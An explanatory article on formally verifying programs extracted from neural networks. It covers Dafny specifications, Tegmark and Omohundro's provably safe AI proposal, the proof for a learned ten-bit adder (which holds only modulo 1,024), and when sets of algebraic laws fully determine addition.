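# Proving that a program extracted from a neural network computes the intended function

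## What it means to prove a learned program correct

Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking every step, that a program does what it should on every input it may receive. Chip designers have relied on it for decades, and a few teams have verified whole pieces of software. It is hard to apply to neural networks. A network learns a task from examples, and what it learns is spread over a large table of numbers, its parameters, which no person wrote and nobody can read like a program.

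Since 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several colleagues have promoted letting a network learn a task, turning what it has learned into ordinary code, and proving things about the code. Tegmark's main example was addition. But proving that a program adds correctly requires a statement of what addition is, and someone who can write that statement may have nothing left to learn from the network.

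### A specification, a program and a proof

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, written apart from how the program does it. The program itself is the implementation. The official guide to Dafny, a programming language that comes with its own verifier, introduces both with the absolute value, the operation that turns −5 into 5 and leaves 5 alone. In Dafny a version of it takes a few lines:

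```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures y >= 0
  ensures y == x || y == -x
{
  if x >= 0 { y := x; } else { y := -x; }
}
```

The line in braces is the implementation. The two lines that begin with `ensures` are postconditions, statements that must be true of the output after the program runs on an allowed input. One requires the result to be zero or more, and the other requires it to be either the input or its negative. Together they allow exactly one result for each x, but they contain no instructions for computing it.

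Dafny checks the program without running it. It translates the code and the postconditions into logical formulas and passes them to an automated solver, which tries to prove that no input violates the postconditions. For this program, the proof is short enough to follow by hand. If x is zero or more, the program returns x, which is not negative and equals x, so both postconditions hold. If x is negative, the program returns −x, which is positive and which the second postcondition allows, so both hold again. Every integer falls under one of these cases, so the proof covers all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

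The value of the proof depends on the postconditions. If the only postcondition is `ensures y >= 0`, a program that always returns 0 also passes verification, as the Dafny guide demonstrates, and so does one that always returns 7. A specification that several functions satisfy is called a partial specification. Adding the second line makes this a complete specification, meaning that exactly one function satisfies it.

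Testing, unlike proof, checks a program only on chosen inputs, by comparing its outputs with answers worked out in advance. *Basic Specifications*, a Viper Project tutorial on verifying Go programs, gives example tests for an absolute value function, with the inputs −5, 0 and 1. The function takes 32-bit integers, which run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest of these has no positive counterpart, and in Go, negating it gives the same negative number. So the obvious code passes all three tests but gives a negative answer for one of the more than four billion possible inputs.

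A programmer can exclude the awkward value by adding a precondition, a statement that must hold before the program runs, such as `requires x > -2147483648`. Callers must then never supply that value, and Dafny requires a proof of this at every call. Dafny's `int` type has no smallest or largest value, so the version above needs no precondition. For the same reason, a proof over Dafny's integers does not automatically cover the same code on a 32-bit machine.

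A tester could try every value of a single 32-bit input. Two such inputs have about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible pairs of values, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion pairs a second. Addition on numbers of any length has infinitely many input pairs, so testing cannot cover them all.

A verifier cannot check a loop one round at a time when the number of rounds is unknown, so the programmer, or nowadays a language model, supplies a loop invariant, which is a statement that holds before the loop starts and that every round preserves. Dafny may reject a correct program because the solver has not found the proof, and according to the guide, it can be difficult to tell this from a real conflict between code and specification.

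A verified program consists of an implementation, a specification and a proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for language models that write such programs, defines its task by these three parts, whereas in older coding benchmarks the code only has to pass a finite set of tests. The proof shows only that the implementation meets the specification, so if the specification contains a mistake, the program can be wrong even though the proof is valid.

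### Tegmark and Omohundro's four steps

Tegmark and the researcher Steve Omohundro wanted such proofs for much more than arithmetic. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argued that humanity can safely control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across the board, only if the software it deploys carries a machine-checkable proof that it obeys requirements people have set. Software of this kind is proof-carrying code, an idea that goes back to George Necula's thesis of 1998. Producing it takes four steps:

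1. Discover the algorithm, or the knowledge, that the task needs.
2. Write the specification.
3. Generate code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that it does.

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that machine learning already handles discovery better than people do for many tasks. Nobody knows how to program by hand a translator or a chatbot as good as the trained ones. But what the network has discovered remains inaccessible inside it. They want humans to stay in charge of the specification, with AGI helping to ensure that it includes every desirable property.

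Even untrusted machines can write the program and its proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so the search may be enormous, whereas a checker only has to go through the one proof it receives. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, that takes about 300 lines of Python. Their scheme lets AI write the code and the proof but never the checker. People then don't need to read the code or the proof, provided that the specification and the checker are correct.

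In 2023 the pair called generating the code and proving it "the two really hard steps". Engineers had verified a complete operating-system kernel, seL4, but only with a huge amount of human labour. Language models have since greatly reduced the labour both steps require. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Tegmark, reports tests in which off-the-shelf models were given formal specifications and wrote both code and proof. This is called vericoding, as opposed to "vibe coding" from a description in plain English. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, and the success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians.

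The same paper reports that on an easier task, getting an existing program through the Dafny verifier, models' success rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Tegmark (2025) repeated these figures in *Provably Safe AI*, a short conference talk. The 96% somewhat overstates what any single model achieved. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that describes the re-evaluation behind the figures, 96% is the share of problems that at least one model solved, and the best single model reached about 89%. The improvement is still real. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) had a single system verify 725 of the 782 programs in that test set, or 92.7%. They also found that verification and run-time tests measure different aspects of the code, so a high score on one cannot replace testing the other.

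### Two ways to get the program

Tegmark and Omohundro saw two ways to get from a neural network to a program. In one, vericoding, a language model writes the code itself, much as a human programmer does. They had reservations about relying on this alone because people are the only species that can put what they know into code fairly well. A model that could convert all its own black-box knowledge might therefore have to be at AGI level already, which some researchers would consider too late.

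The alternative is extraction. A separate system, which Tegmark calls an AI neuroscientist, works out the trained network's algorithm from its weights, the parameters that link its parts. The extracted program is ordinary code that reproduces what the network has learned. This is an ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks perform their computations. Tegmark and Omohundro expect to convert networks to code without losing performance, because in their view the strength of neural networks lies in learning. During training, calculus can be used to determine how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, but there is no equivalent method for searching through all possible Python programs. Once training has found a good algorithm, conventional software can run it just as well.

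Extraction has moved more slowly than vericoding. *Weights to Code* (2026) presents a method for recovering Python programs from a specially designed variant of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) deals with ordinary language models, but only with their attention heads, the components that set how much weight each word in a text gets when the model processes another. Its method combines the two routes by having a language model look at a head's attention patterns and write Python programs to reproduce them. For a substantial fraction of the patterns, a program can replace the head without much change in the model's behaviour. Such programs are useful for understanding a model, but an approximation of one component is still far from a complete program that could be proved to, say, add correctly.

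Tegmark (2026), in the September 2026 talk *Neural network interpretability*, still describes the ultimate challenge as getting AI systems to export the algorithms they have learned into formally verified code. Some of the practical work around him starts instead from code that people wrote. His Beneficial AI Foundation has joined the messaging service Signal and the organisation that develops Lean to verify the Signal protocol and the Rust code that implements it (Lean FRO, 2026).

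In vericoding, the model receives a specification and writes code to satisfy it. A network that learns from examples is trained without one, so somebody has to write the specification after the program has been extracted, when only the proof remains to be done.

### The learned adder and Mayer's question

Tegmark's evidence that extraction and proof can work together was a small experiment with addition, which he described in his 2023 TED talk, *How to Keep AI Under Control* (reprinted by Kekenet with a Chinese translation). He and his collaborators trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps an internal state, to add binary numbers using the method children learn at school, working from right to left and carrying when necessary. An automatic tool then distilled the learned algorithm into a Python program, and they used Dafny to prove that the program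 correctly adds "any numbers, not just the numbers that were in your training data".

A network can get every example in its finite training set right and still make mistakes on other numbers. A proof rules out such mistakes in the extracted program if it proves that the program performs addition. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, repeated his earlier account to a smaller audience that December. He named Ziming Liu as his collaborator and called the adder a toy example, meant to show only that the approach is not impossible. He did not say in either talk what statement of addition he had given to Dafny.

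Johannes C. Mayer discussed this moment of the TED talk in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, a LessWrong post from 22 December 2023. He endorsed having some people work on the project, though in secret once it began to work well. His largest worry was about specifications that refer to the physical world. He could imagine specifying a chess player or a theorem searcher, whose whole environment is logical, but saw no way at present to write down formally that a program must not kill humans. Addition is also purely logical and so easier to specify, but Mayer still asked how to prove that the extracted program adds all numbers correctly "without already knowing the add function." If you had the function, he observed, you could show that the program is equivalent to it.

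He answered the question himself, writing that you do not necessarily need the add function, but you do need to know exactly which properties a program must satisfy to add all numbers correctly.

Mayer's post also discusses property-based testing, in which a programmer states a general property, for instance that swapping the two inputs of an adder leaves the sum unchanged, and a tool tries it on many automatically generated inputs. His example of such a tool is "Hypnosis", by which he probably meant Hypothesis, a widely used Python library. Its maintainer, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), describes it in *Formal Verification is Overrated* as going directly from properties to the implementation and skipping the specification. Mayer claims that people who write tests in this style frequently find that they have accidentally reimplemented the code they wanted to test. He expects a similar problem with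 Tegmark's method because it too begins with someone defining the properties a program should satisfy.

Mayer also expects a specification of correctness to be much shorter, on average, than the program that meets it, because the program has to specify a process as well as the properties of its output.

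## A learned adder and what its proof establishes

Tegmark's talks did not specify the statement of addition he had given to Dafny. That statement appeared in February 2024, less than two months after Mayer's post, in *Opening the AI black box* by Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), including Tegmark and Ziming Liu. The paper presents their extraction method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), along with the Python program and the full Dafny code.

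### From network to Python

MIPS needs only examples of inputs with their correct outputs. For binary addition, each example is two ten-bit numbers and the ten bits of the answer, all written with the units bit first. The method trains a network on these examples, simplifies it, converts it into a finite state machine and looks for short formulas that describe the machine.

The network is recurrent. In column i it combines the two new bits, x<sub>i</sub>, with its hidden state from the column before, h<sub>i−1</sub>, which is a short list of numbers. From the new hidden state it computes an output bit, y<sub>i</sub>:

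h<sub>i</sub> = f(h<sub>i−1</sub>, x<sub>i</sub>)

y<sub>i</sub> = g(h<sub>i</sub>)

Here f and g are small neural networks. Michaud and colleagues wanted the simplest network that could do the task, since it would be the easiest to read. Five numbers describe a network's size: the length of the hidden state, and the width and depth of f and of g. That gives about 75 million possible sizes. An automatic search starts with very small networks and trains five at each size it tries, from different random starting points. It moves to larger sizes until one network answers all 65,536 examples in a test batch correctly, then looks for a smaller one that also does. For addition, the search ended with a hidden state of two numbers.

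Even a network this small is hard to read, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. For example, one network might store the numbers u and v in its hidden state, while another stores u + v and u − v, recovers u and v from them, and gives identical outputs. Which version training produces depends on the random starting point. MIPS therefore applies a series of "normalizers", most of which change the coordinates of the hidden state to make the weights simpler without affecting the outputs. The last one rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

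Another task from the paper, adding up the last five numbers in a list, shows the effect most clearly. Without the normalizers, MIPS produced a program that updates five variables with formulas like `-b+e-x+472`. With them, it produced one that stores the last five numbers and adds them.

The next step depends on the hidden states falling into a small number of groups, although in principle they could take any values in a continuous range. When Michaud and colleagues plotted about 10,000 hidden states from the addition network, the points formed four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which turned out to be the output bit and the carry. The training examples give the digits of the answers but not the carries, so the network learned to keep track of the carry without being shown it.

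With four clusters in place of a continuous range, the network becomes a finite state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input. To match each cluster to a pair of bits, MIPS tries all 24 possible assignments and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program.

Each entry in the table is now a bit that depends on a few other bits, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces it. One correct formula is always available, because it is possible to list every combination of inputs that gives 1 and join them with "or". Such formulas can be very long. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, MIPS also tries a formula based on how many of them are 1. This works for the carry, which is 1 exactly when at least two of the three bits involved (the two digits and the incoming carry) are 1. A template places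 the chosen formulas inside a loop. With clearer variable names and without its redundant assignments, the resulting program is:

```
def f(s, t):
    carry = 0
    answer = []
    for i in range(10):
        out = carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i]
        carry = carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1
        answer.append(out)
    return answer
```

The inputs `s` and `t` are the two numbers, and `s[i]` and `t[i]` are their digits in the current column. The symbol `^` means "exclusive or", which for three bits gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Engineers call this version of the school method a ripple-carry adder.

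To add 7 and 3, the program receives 7 as 1, 1, 1 followed by seven zeros, and 3 as 1, 1 followed by eight zeros:

| Column value | Digit of 7 | Digit of 3 | Carry in | Number of ones | Output bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 to 512 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

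The output has ones in the columns worth 2 and 8, which makes 10.

### The other 61 tasks

Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 small tasks and got a correct program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when given a short example from the training data and three attempts. It failed on binary addition, one of 13 tasks that only MIPS solved. The comparison is now dated, and the team warned even then that it could not show MIPS to be better than language models, which can write much more complicated programs. They had also removed every task that their networks failed to learn, so 32 out of 62 measures how often extraction works after training has succeeded.

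The success with addition was narrow. The team also trained networks to add in bases 3 to 7. The school method is the same in every base, and the networks reached perfect accuracy on a test batch in all five, but MIPS could not extract a correct program from any of them. The team gives two general reasons why extraction fails. Sometimes noise in the hidden states puts a few wrong entries in the table, so the search for a formula fails. In other tasks, such as finding the most frequent digit so far, the network stores information as a continuous quantity and doesn't have a small set of states to find.

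### The Dafny listing

Dafny cannot check Python directly, so the team converted the program to Dafny by hand and added the annotations the verifier needs. They say this work should be automated. The Dafny version represents bits as true and false and writes each output bit straight into the result. Its precondition requires both inputs to have ten bits, and its first postcondition requires the same of the output.

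The next postcondition is the carry rule. With r for the output, ⊕ for "exclusive or" and the columns numbered from 0, it requires for every column i that

r<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub> ⊕ t<sub>i</sub> ⊕ k<sub>i</sub>

Here k<sub>i</sub> is shorthand for the carry from the column before. In column 0 it is false, and in every later column

k<sub>i</sub> = (s<sub>i−1</sub> or t<sub>i−1</sub>) and not (r<sub>i−1</sub> and (s<sub>i−1</sub> ⊕ t<sub>i−1</sub>))

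A postcondition can refer only to inputs and outputs, so it must express the carry into a column in terms of the previous column's input digits and output bit. If both digits were 1, there was a carry, and if both were 0, there wasn't. If only one was 1, there was a carry exactly when the output bit was 0, because that means a carry came in and made two ones.

The carry rule and the length condition together determine the whole output, because the first column has no incoming carry and each column then determines the next. But the rule describes the same procedure as the program, and nearly the same expression appears in the code as a loop invariant. A proof that the program carries properly would therefore tell little to anyone who doubted that carrying gives correct sums.

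The last postcondition, `ensures BitAddition(s, t) == sresult`, makes the connection to addition. It requires the output, `sresult`, to equal the result of `BitAddition`, which the listing defines separately:

```
function BitAddition(s: array<bool>, t: array<bool>): seq<bool>
  reads s
  reads t
  requires s.Length == 10 && t.Length == 10
{
  var a: bv10 := ArrayToBv10(s);
  var b: bv10 := ArrayToBv10(t);
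  var c: bv10 := a + b;
  Bv10ToSeq(c)
}
```

The type `bv10` is a vector of ten bits, and Dafny has a built-in `+` for such vectors. `BitAddition` packs each list of bits into a vector, adds the vectors with `+` and unpacks the answer. It is a reference implementation, a trusted program that defines the correct answer. So the team did already have the add function for this proof, and they showed that the extracted program is equivalent to it, as Mayer had suggested.

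The two conversion functions are also part of the specification, so a reader has to check them to know what Dafny proved. For example, if they treated the first bit in each list as the highest, `BitAddition` would carry in the opposite direction and the correct program would fail verification.

The loop invariant lets the verifier show that the program follows the carry rule. The listing contains no lemma or other written argument connecting that rule to the built-in sum, so the automated solver has to prove the connection itself. This is much easier for exactly ten bits than for numbers of any length.

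### Addition modulo 1,024

Ten bits can represent the numbers from 0 to 1,023, but the sum of two such numbers may need an eleventh bit. A `bv10` has no room for it, so `+` drops it. The extracted program does the same, since it computes the last carry and then leaves the loop without adding it to the output. What Dafny proved is therefore

f(x, y) = (x + y) mod 1,024, for all x and y from 0 to 1,023,

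where "mod 1,024" means the remainder after division by 1,024. If the inputs are 1,023 and 1, the first column contains two ones, which gives 0 and a carry. Every later column contains a 1, a 0 and the carry, which again gives 0 and a carry. The output is ten zeros, so according to the program 1,023 + 1 is 0. Likewise, 600 + 500 gives 76.

The verified program does not return the ordinary sum for almost half of all permitted inputs. For a given x, exactly x of the possible values of y make the sum 1,024 or more, so the total is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 1,023 = 523,776 pairs out of 1,048,576. The proof is still valid because the program and the postcondition both drop the last carry. To get a theorem about ordinary addition of ten-bit numbers, the program would have to return that carry as an eleventh output bit, and the postcondition would have to compare the result with a sum of wider vectors.

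Michaud and colleagues wrote that the proof shows their adder "correctly adds *any* binary numbers, not merely those in the test set". The claim remained in the peer-reviewed version, also titled *Opening the AI Black Box*, which Michaud, Liao and colleagues published in *Entropy* in December 2024. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because the precondition excludes numbers longer than ten bits and large sums lose their top bit. But the proof does cover every pair of ten-bit numbers, including untested ones, so the contrast with the test set is fair.

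The algorithm is also more general than the theorem. If the loop ran for n columns, it would add n-bit numbers modulo 2<sup>n</sup>, and a person could prove this by induction on n. But Dafny didn't check that program, and a postcondition about `bv10` could not express the general result. Expressing it would require a definition of addition that holds for numbers of every length, for instance one based on its defining properties.

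A proof was also less necessary with only ten bits, because an ordinary computer can run this short loop on all 1,048,576 input pairs in seconds. That test would have been as conclusive as the proof, and it would have checked the original Python rather than a translation. Like the proof, it would still have needed a definition of the correct answers, such as Python's own expression `(x + y) % 1024`.

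Testing on a random sample is a different matter. A batch of 65,536 examples sounds large, and it equals one sixteenth of the possible pairs. If a program gave the wrong answer for a single pair, a batch drawn uniformly at random would contain that pair with a probability of

1 − (1 − 1/1,048,576)<sup>65,536</sup> ≈ 0.06,

or about 6%. The program would have to be wrong on about 48 pairs before the batch had a 95% chance of revealing it. Errors confined to a single input do occur in practice, as with the 32-bit absolute value function that fails only on the lowest number.

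### The network and the program

The team checked the neural network mainly on a random batch of this size. The Dafny proof covers only the program and contains none of the network's weights. The evidence that the network and the program compute the same function is that both gave correct answers on the examples the team tried.

The standard for accepting a network was also somewhat lenient. According to the paper, every network achieved perfect accuracy on at least one test batch, so some may have made mistakes on others. The adder's reported error on test data, however, was zero.

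The network and the program could still differ on an untested input. The network's hidden states lie close to the centres of the four clusters, and the program replaces each cluster with an exact pair of bits. An unusual input might push the hidden state into the space between clusters, where the network's answer would no longer match the program's. With longer numbers, small deviations might also build up from column to column in the network. They can't build up in the program because its bits are exact, so the program would then be more accurate than the network.

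How much this matters depends on whether people use the program or the network. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, the program replaces the network, so an inaccurate extraction does no harm if the program passes verification. If the network stays in use and the program only explains it, the proof guarantees nothing about the network. The journal version opens with the question of how to ensure that AI models truly implement their intended functions, but the proof for the adder ensures this only for the program.

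Running a network this small on all 2<sup>20</sup> input pairs would show whether it adds correctly. When there are too many inputs for that, the alternative is to prove something about the network's weights.

### Proofs about the weights

Some researchers have done this for very small transformers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 of them to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of the 64<sup>4</sup> = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The theorems put a lower limit on a network's accuracy:

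E[score(t<sub>max</sub>, M(t))] ≥ b

Here t is a random input, M(t) is the network's answer and t<sub>max</sub> is the true maximum. The score is 1 if M(t) equals t<sub>max</sub> and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all inputs. The theorem includes the target function as t<sub>max</sub>. Gross and colleagues note that the same template can cover any aspect of performance that has a formal specification.

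Each proof combines a computation with a mathematical argument. The computation takes a network's weights and returns a number, and the argument shows that this number cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. The simplest computation runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2<sup>47</sup> arithmetic operations. The team could run it only for inputs of up to four numbers.

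They found shorter proofs by studying how the networks work. Each network has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it and then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference. One proof uses this to consider only inputs with at most three distinct values, and assumes the least favourable order for the rest. It needs about 2<sup>25</sup> operations, about four million times fewer, and guarantees 95.31% accuracy on average across the 151 networks. A proof that relies more heavily on the explanation is another 16 times shorter, but guarantees only 70.2%.

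The guarantee falls because the explanation is incomplete. The parts of a network that nobody understands look like noise, and a proof has to assume that the noise from different parts combines in the worst possible way, so the assumed error can be very large even if the actual noise is small. Gross and colleagues regard this as a key obstacle to compact proofs. It is likely to be worse in larger networks, where errors can build up through more parts.

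Their guarantee of 95.31% accuracy allows errors on up to about 787,000 inputs without identifying them, whereas the adder's Dafny proof rules out every departure from its specification. But their guarantee applies to the trained network itself, so it doesn't depend on a faithful extraction.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), advised by Gross, produced compact proofs for a different kind of task, computing the operation of a group, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into another element of the set and obeys a few laws. The numbers from 0 to 1,023 form a group under addition modulo 1,024, so the theorem about the learned adder also concerns a group. The accuracy of a network trained on a group can only mean agreement with the group's operation. For a finite group, that operation is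 a table with one entry for each pair of elements, which the person who trains the network needs anyway to supply the right answers.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a network running on a real machine differs slightly from its mathematical description. Gross and colleagues account for this in a separate part of their proofs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) starts from this problem and treats networks as ordinary C programs. It presents 912 verification problems, ranging from single components to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Eight leading software verifiers solved 11% of the problems on average and gave a wrong verdict on about 3%. In these problems, too, people wrote the properties that the verifiers checked.

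Given these results, Tegmark's group understandably prefers to verify a short program. Extracting such a program from a network that does something more useful than addition is harder than verifying it.

### Programs for attention heads

The networks in the MIPS experiments were tiny, and the largest hidden state any task required had 81 numbers. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, from June 2026, applies extraction to all 1,664 attention heads in four real language models, the largest being Llama-3B. The final programs came from fewer than 4,000 candidates, which cost about $150 to generate.

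The researchers measured how closely each program matched a head by comparing the weights that the two assigned to every pair of words. They added up the smaller weight from each comparison and divided the total by the sum of the larger weights, so a perfect copy would score 100%. With the best available program for each head, the average score was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B.

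The best program for a head was rarely the one written for it, and in GPT-2 a program written for another head did better in 95.8% of cases. This suggests that many of the programs capture behavior that heads share, such as giving most of their weight to the first word of the text, but miss much of what is specific to each head.

Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, by as little as 16% on average. The increase was this small partly because the best-matched heads were replaced first, and some of those heads hardly matter. In TinyLlama, switching off up to about a quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs did less damage than switching them off at every level tested, so the programs in those models must reproduce something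 the model uses.

The researchers measured how closely the programs matched the heads on sample texts but did not prove that they match. A proof would also need a specification, and nobody has one for an attention head. Dafny's `+` served as the specification for the adder, but the only reference implementation for a head is the head itself. Even a proof that a program matches the head exactly would not show that the head does what it should.

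## When a list of properties fixes a function

The Dafny proof of the learned adder compares the program with a built-in `+`. Mayer had suggested that a list of properties could be used instead, provided that whoever wrote it knew exactly which properties a program must satisfy to add correctly. Such a list has to exclude every function except addition, but the laws of addition taught at school also hold for other functions.

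### Complete, partial and wrong specifications

A specification is complete if exactly one candidate function satisfies all its properties, so completeness depends on which functions are candidates. For example, there are 1,024<sup>1,048,576</sup> functions that map two ten-bit numbers to a ten-bit number, since each of the 1,048,576 input pairs can have any of 1,024 outputs. Each property rules out the functions that violate it. If more than one function remains, the specification is partial. If none remains, the properties contradict each other and no program can satisfy them.

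*FitSpec* (Braquehais and Runciman, 2016) defines completeness in the same way and illustrates it with `not`, the operation that swaps true and false. Applying `not` twice gives back the original value. The function that returns its input unchanged also has this property, so the property alone is a partial specification. If we also require that `not` of true is false, only one function remains. Two programs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs count as the same function here, so even a complete specification doesn't determine which algorithm a program uses.

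A specification can be wrong because the target function violates it, because other functions also satisfy it, or both. The property f(x, y) ≥ x holds for ordinary addition of non-negative numbers, but it has both faults as a requirement on the ten-bit adder. Addition modulo 1,024 violates it whenever x + y reaches 1,024, and the maximum of x and y always satisfies it. A complete specification can still have the first fault, because someone who confuses two operations can completely specify the wrong one.

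The first fault is easier to notice because it makes a correct program fail verification, which somebody then has to investigate, whereas the second produces no error message.

### Laws that addition shares with other operations

Addition modulo 1,024 obeys three familiar laws, called commutativity, associativity and identity:

f(x, y) = f(y, x)

f(f(x, y), z) = f(x, f(y, z))

f(x, 0) = x

The maximum of two numbers satisfies all three properties. So does bitwise exclusive or (XOR), which writes a 1 in every column where the two numbers' binary digits differ. XOR is addition without carries, so deleting the line that updates `carry` turns the extracted program into XOR. For 7 and 3, addition gives 10, the maximum is 7 and XOR gives 4.

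XOR is a very bad adder. It gives the right sum only if none of the first nine columns contains two ones, since two ones produce a carry that changes the next column. (The adder drops the carry from the tenth column, so that one doesn't matter.) In a random pair of numbers, a given column avoids two ones with probability 3/4. XOR therefore agrees with ten-bit addition on a share of

(3/4)<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.075

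of all pairs, or 78,732 of them. Yet a property-based test of the three laws would pass it every time, on any number of inputs.

More laws of the same kind help only a little. In addition modulo 1,024, every x has an inverse, a number that gives 0 when added to x (1,024 − x, or 0 if x is 0). Adding this law to the list rules out the maximum but not XOR, since x XOR x = 0. The four laws together define a commutative group, and there are 42 structurally different commutative groups with 1,024 elements.

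These laws are weak because they mostly compare outputs with other outputs. Only the identity law gives actual values, and together with commutativity it settles just the 2,047 pairs that contain a 0. The three laws don't determine 1 + 1, because addition, maximum and XOR all satisfy them but give 2, 1 and 0 respectively. Braquehais and Runciman met the same problem when they wrote properties for a library of graph operations, and remarked that an algebraic law such as commutativity requires only self-consistency.

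### Addition with the numbers relabelled

Even the infinite list of all equations true of addition modulo 1,024 does not fix the function if the equations contain only variables, 0 and the operation itself. The list includes long equations such as "adding together 1,024 copies of x gives 0".

To see why, take any permutation p of the numbers from 0 to 1,023 that leaves 0 in place, and define

f(x, y) = p<sup>−1</sup>(p(x) + p(y)),

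where + is addition modulo 1,024. This operation translates both inputs with p, adds them and translates the answer back. Any calculation with f is then a calculation with + in disguise, so f satisfies every equation that + satisfies.

If p only swaps 1 and 2, then f(1, 1) = p<sup>−1</sup>(2 + 2) = 4 and f(2, 2) = p<sup>−1</sup>(1 + 1) = 1. The operation is still commutative and associative, and 0 is still its identity, but it differs from actual addition on 6,127 pairs, or about 0.6% of all pairs.

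Some permutations give the same operation. If p multiplies each number by a fixed odd number modulo 1,024, then p(x) + p(y) = p(x + y), and f is addition again. There are 512 such permutations, so the 1,023! permutations that fix 0 produce 1,023!/512 different operations. That number has more than 2,600 digits, and only one of the operations is addition.

The single requirement f(1, 1) = 2 would exclude the copy that swaps 1 and 2, but not the copy that swaps 3 and 4. To exclude all the copies, the specification has to connect every number to its place in the counting order.

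### Two equations that leave only addition

The usual definition of addition on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on does this with two equations:

f(x, 0) = x

f(x, y + 1) = f(x, y) + 1

The "+ 1" here means only "the next number", an operation mathematicians call the successor. Understanding it doesn't require knowing how to add two arbitrary numbers.

A short proof by induction shows that the equations leave one function. Suppose f and g both satisfy them. When y is 0, both return x, so they agree. Now suppose they agree for some y and every x. Then

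f(x, y + 1) = f(x, y) + 1 = g(x, y) + 1 = g(x, y + 1),

so they also agree for y + 1. Since counting up from 0 reaches every whole number, they agree everywhere. Addition satisfies both equations, so it is the one function left.

Without the first equation, x + y + 7 passes. Without the second, the maximum and XOR are back.

The same two equations specify the ten-bit adder if the successor of 1,023 is 0. They define addition modulo 1,024 with this successor function and ordinary addition with the usual one on whole numbers.

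The equations also depend on how bits are read as numbers. In the Dafny proof, the two conversion functions defined this. Reading the bits differently would relabel the numbers, as p did.

Finally, the proof assumes that counting up from 0 reaches every input. If y can be a fraction, the function that rounds y down before adding it to x also satisfies both equations, although it gives 2 + 0.5 = 2. *Which data types have w-complete initial algebra specifications?* (Bergstra and Heering, 1989) describes the standard way to exclude such cases, which is to read the equations together with two background conditions, "no junk" and "no confusion". "No junk" means that every element has a name built from the symbols of the specification, such as S(S(0)) for 2, where S is the successor function. This excludes the fractions. "No confusion" means that two names stand for the same element only if the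 equations prove it. This excludes numbers that wrap around, unless an equation makes them do so. Under both conditions, the equations describe a unique structure, up to relabelling.

Bergstra and Heering study a stronger kind of completeness, in which substituting equals for equals is enough to derive every true equation. The two equations for addition aren't complete in this sense, because substitution proves 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 but not the general law x + y = y + x, which needs induction. For addition and multiplication, five more laws (commutativity and associativity for each operation, plus distributivity) make every true equation derivable. If the specification also includes subtraction that stops at 0, no finite list of extra equations is enough. A person can therefore define a function completely and still have to give the verifier extra lemmas about it.

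### Sufficient completeness

In the 1970s, computer scientists studying abstract data types introduced a condition called sufficient completeness to tell whether a set of equations covered every case. The symbols of a specification are either constructors, which build values, or defined functions, which calculate with them. For whole numbers, the constructors are 0 and S, and addition is a defined function. A specification is sufficiently complete if, whenever a defined function is applied to specific values, the equations turn the expression into a value built only from constructors.

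With the two equations for addition, 2 + 1 becomes

S(S(0)) + S(0) = S(S(S(0)) + 0) = S(S(S(0))),

which is 3. The first step uses the second equation to move an S outside, and the second step uses the first equation to remove the 0. Without the first equation, the calculation would stop at S(S(S(0)) + 0) with a plus sign still in it. *Automation of Mathematical Induction as part of the History of Logic* (2013) gives this example of a partial definition, and explains that the Boyer–Moore theorem provers, an influential family of programs for proofs by induction, do not accept definitions with such gaps.

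Sufficient completeness guarantees that each input has at least one answer, but not that it has only one. Careless equations could make 2 + 1 equal to both 3 and 4. For a list with a `remove` operation, *Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) requires each expression without variables to equal exactly one list built from constructors.

No algorithm can decide sufficient completeness for every set of equations. But a definition is always sufficiently complete if it has one equation for 0 and one for S(y), and the second refers only to the smaller number y. The three laws are not sufficiently complete, because they cannot be used to remove the plus sign from 1 + 1.

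### Why examples are never enough

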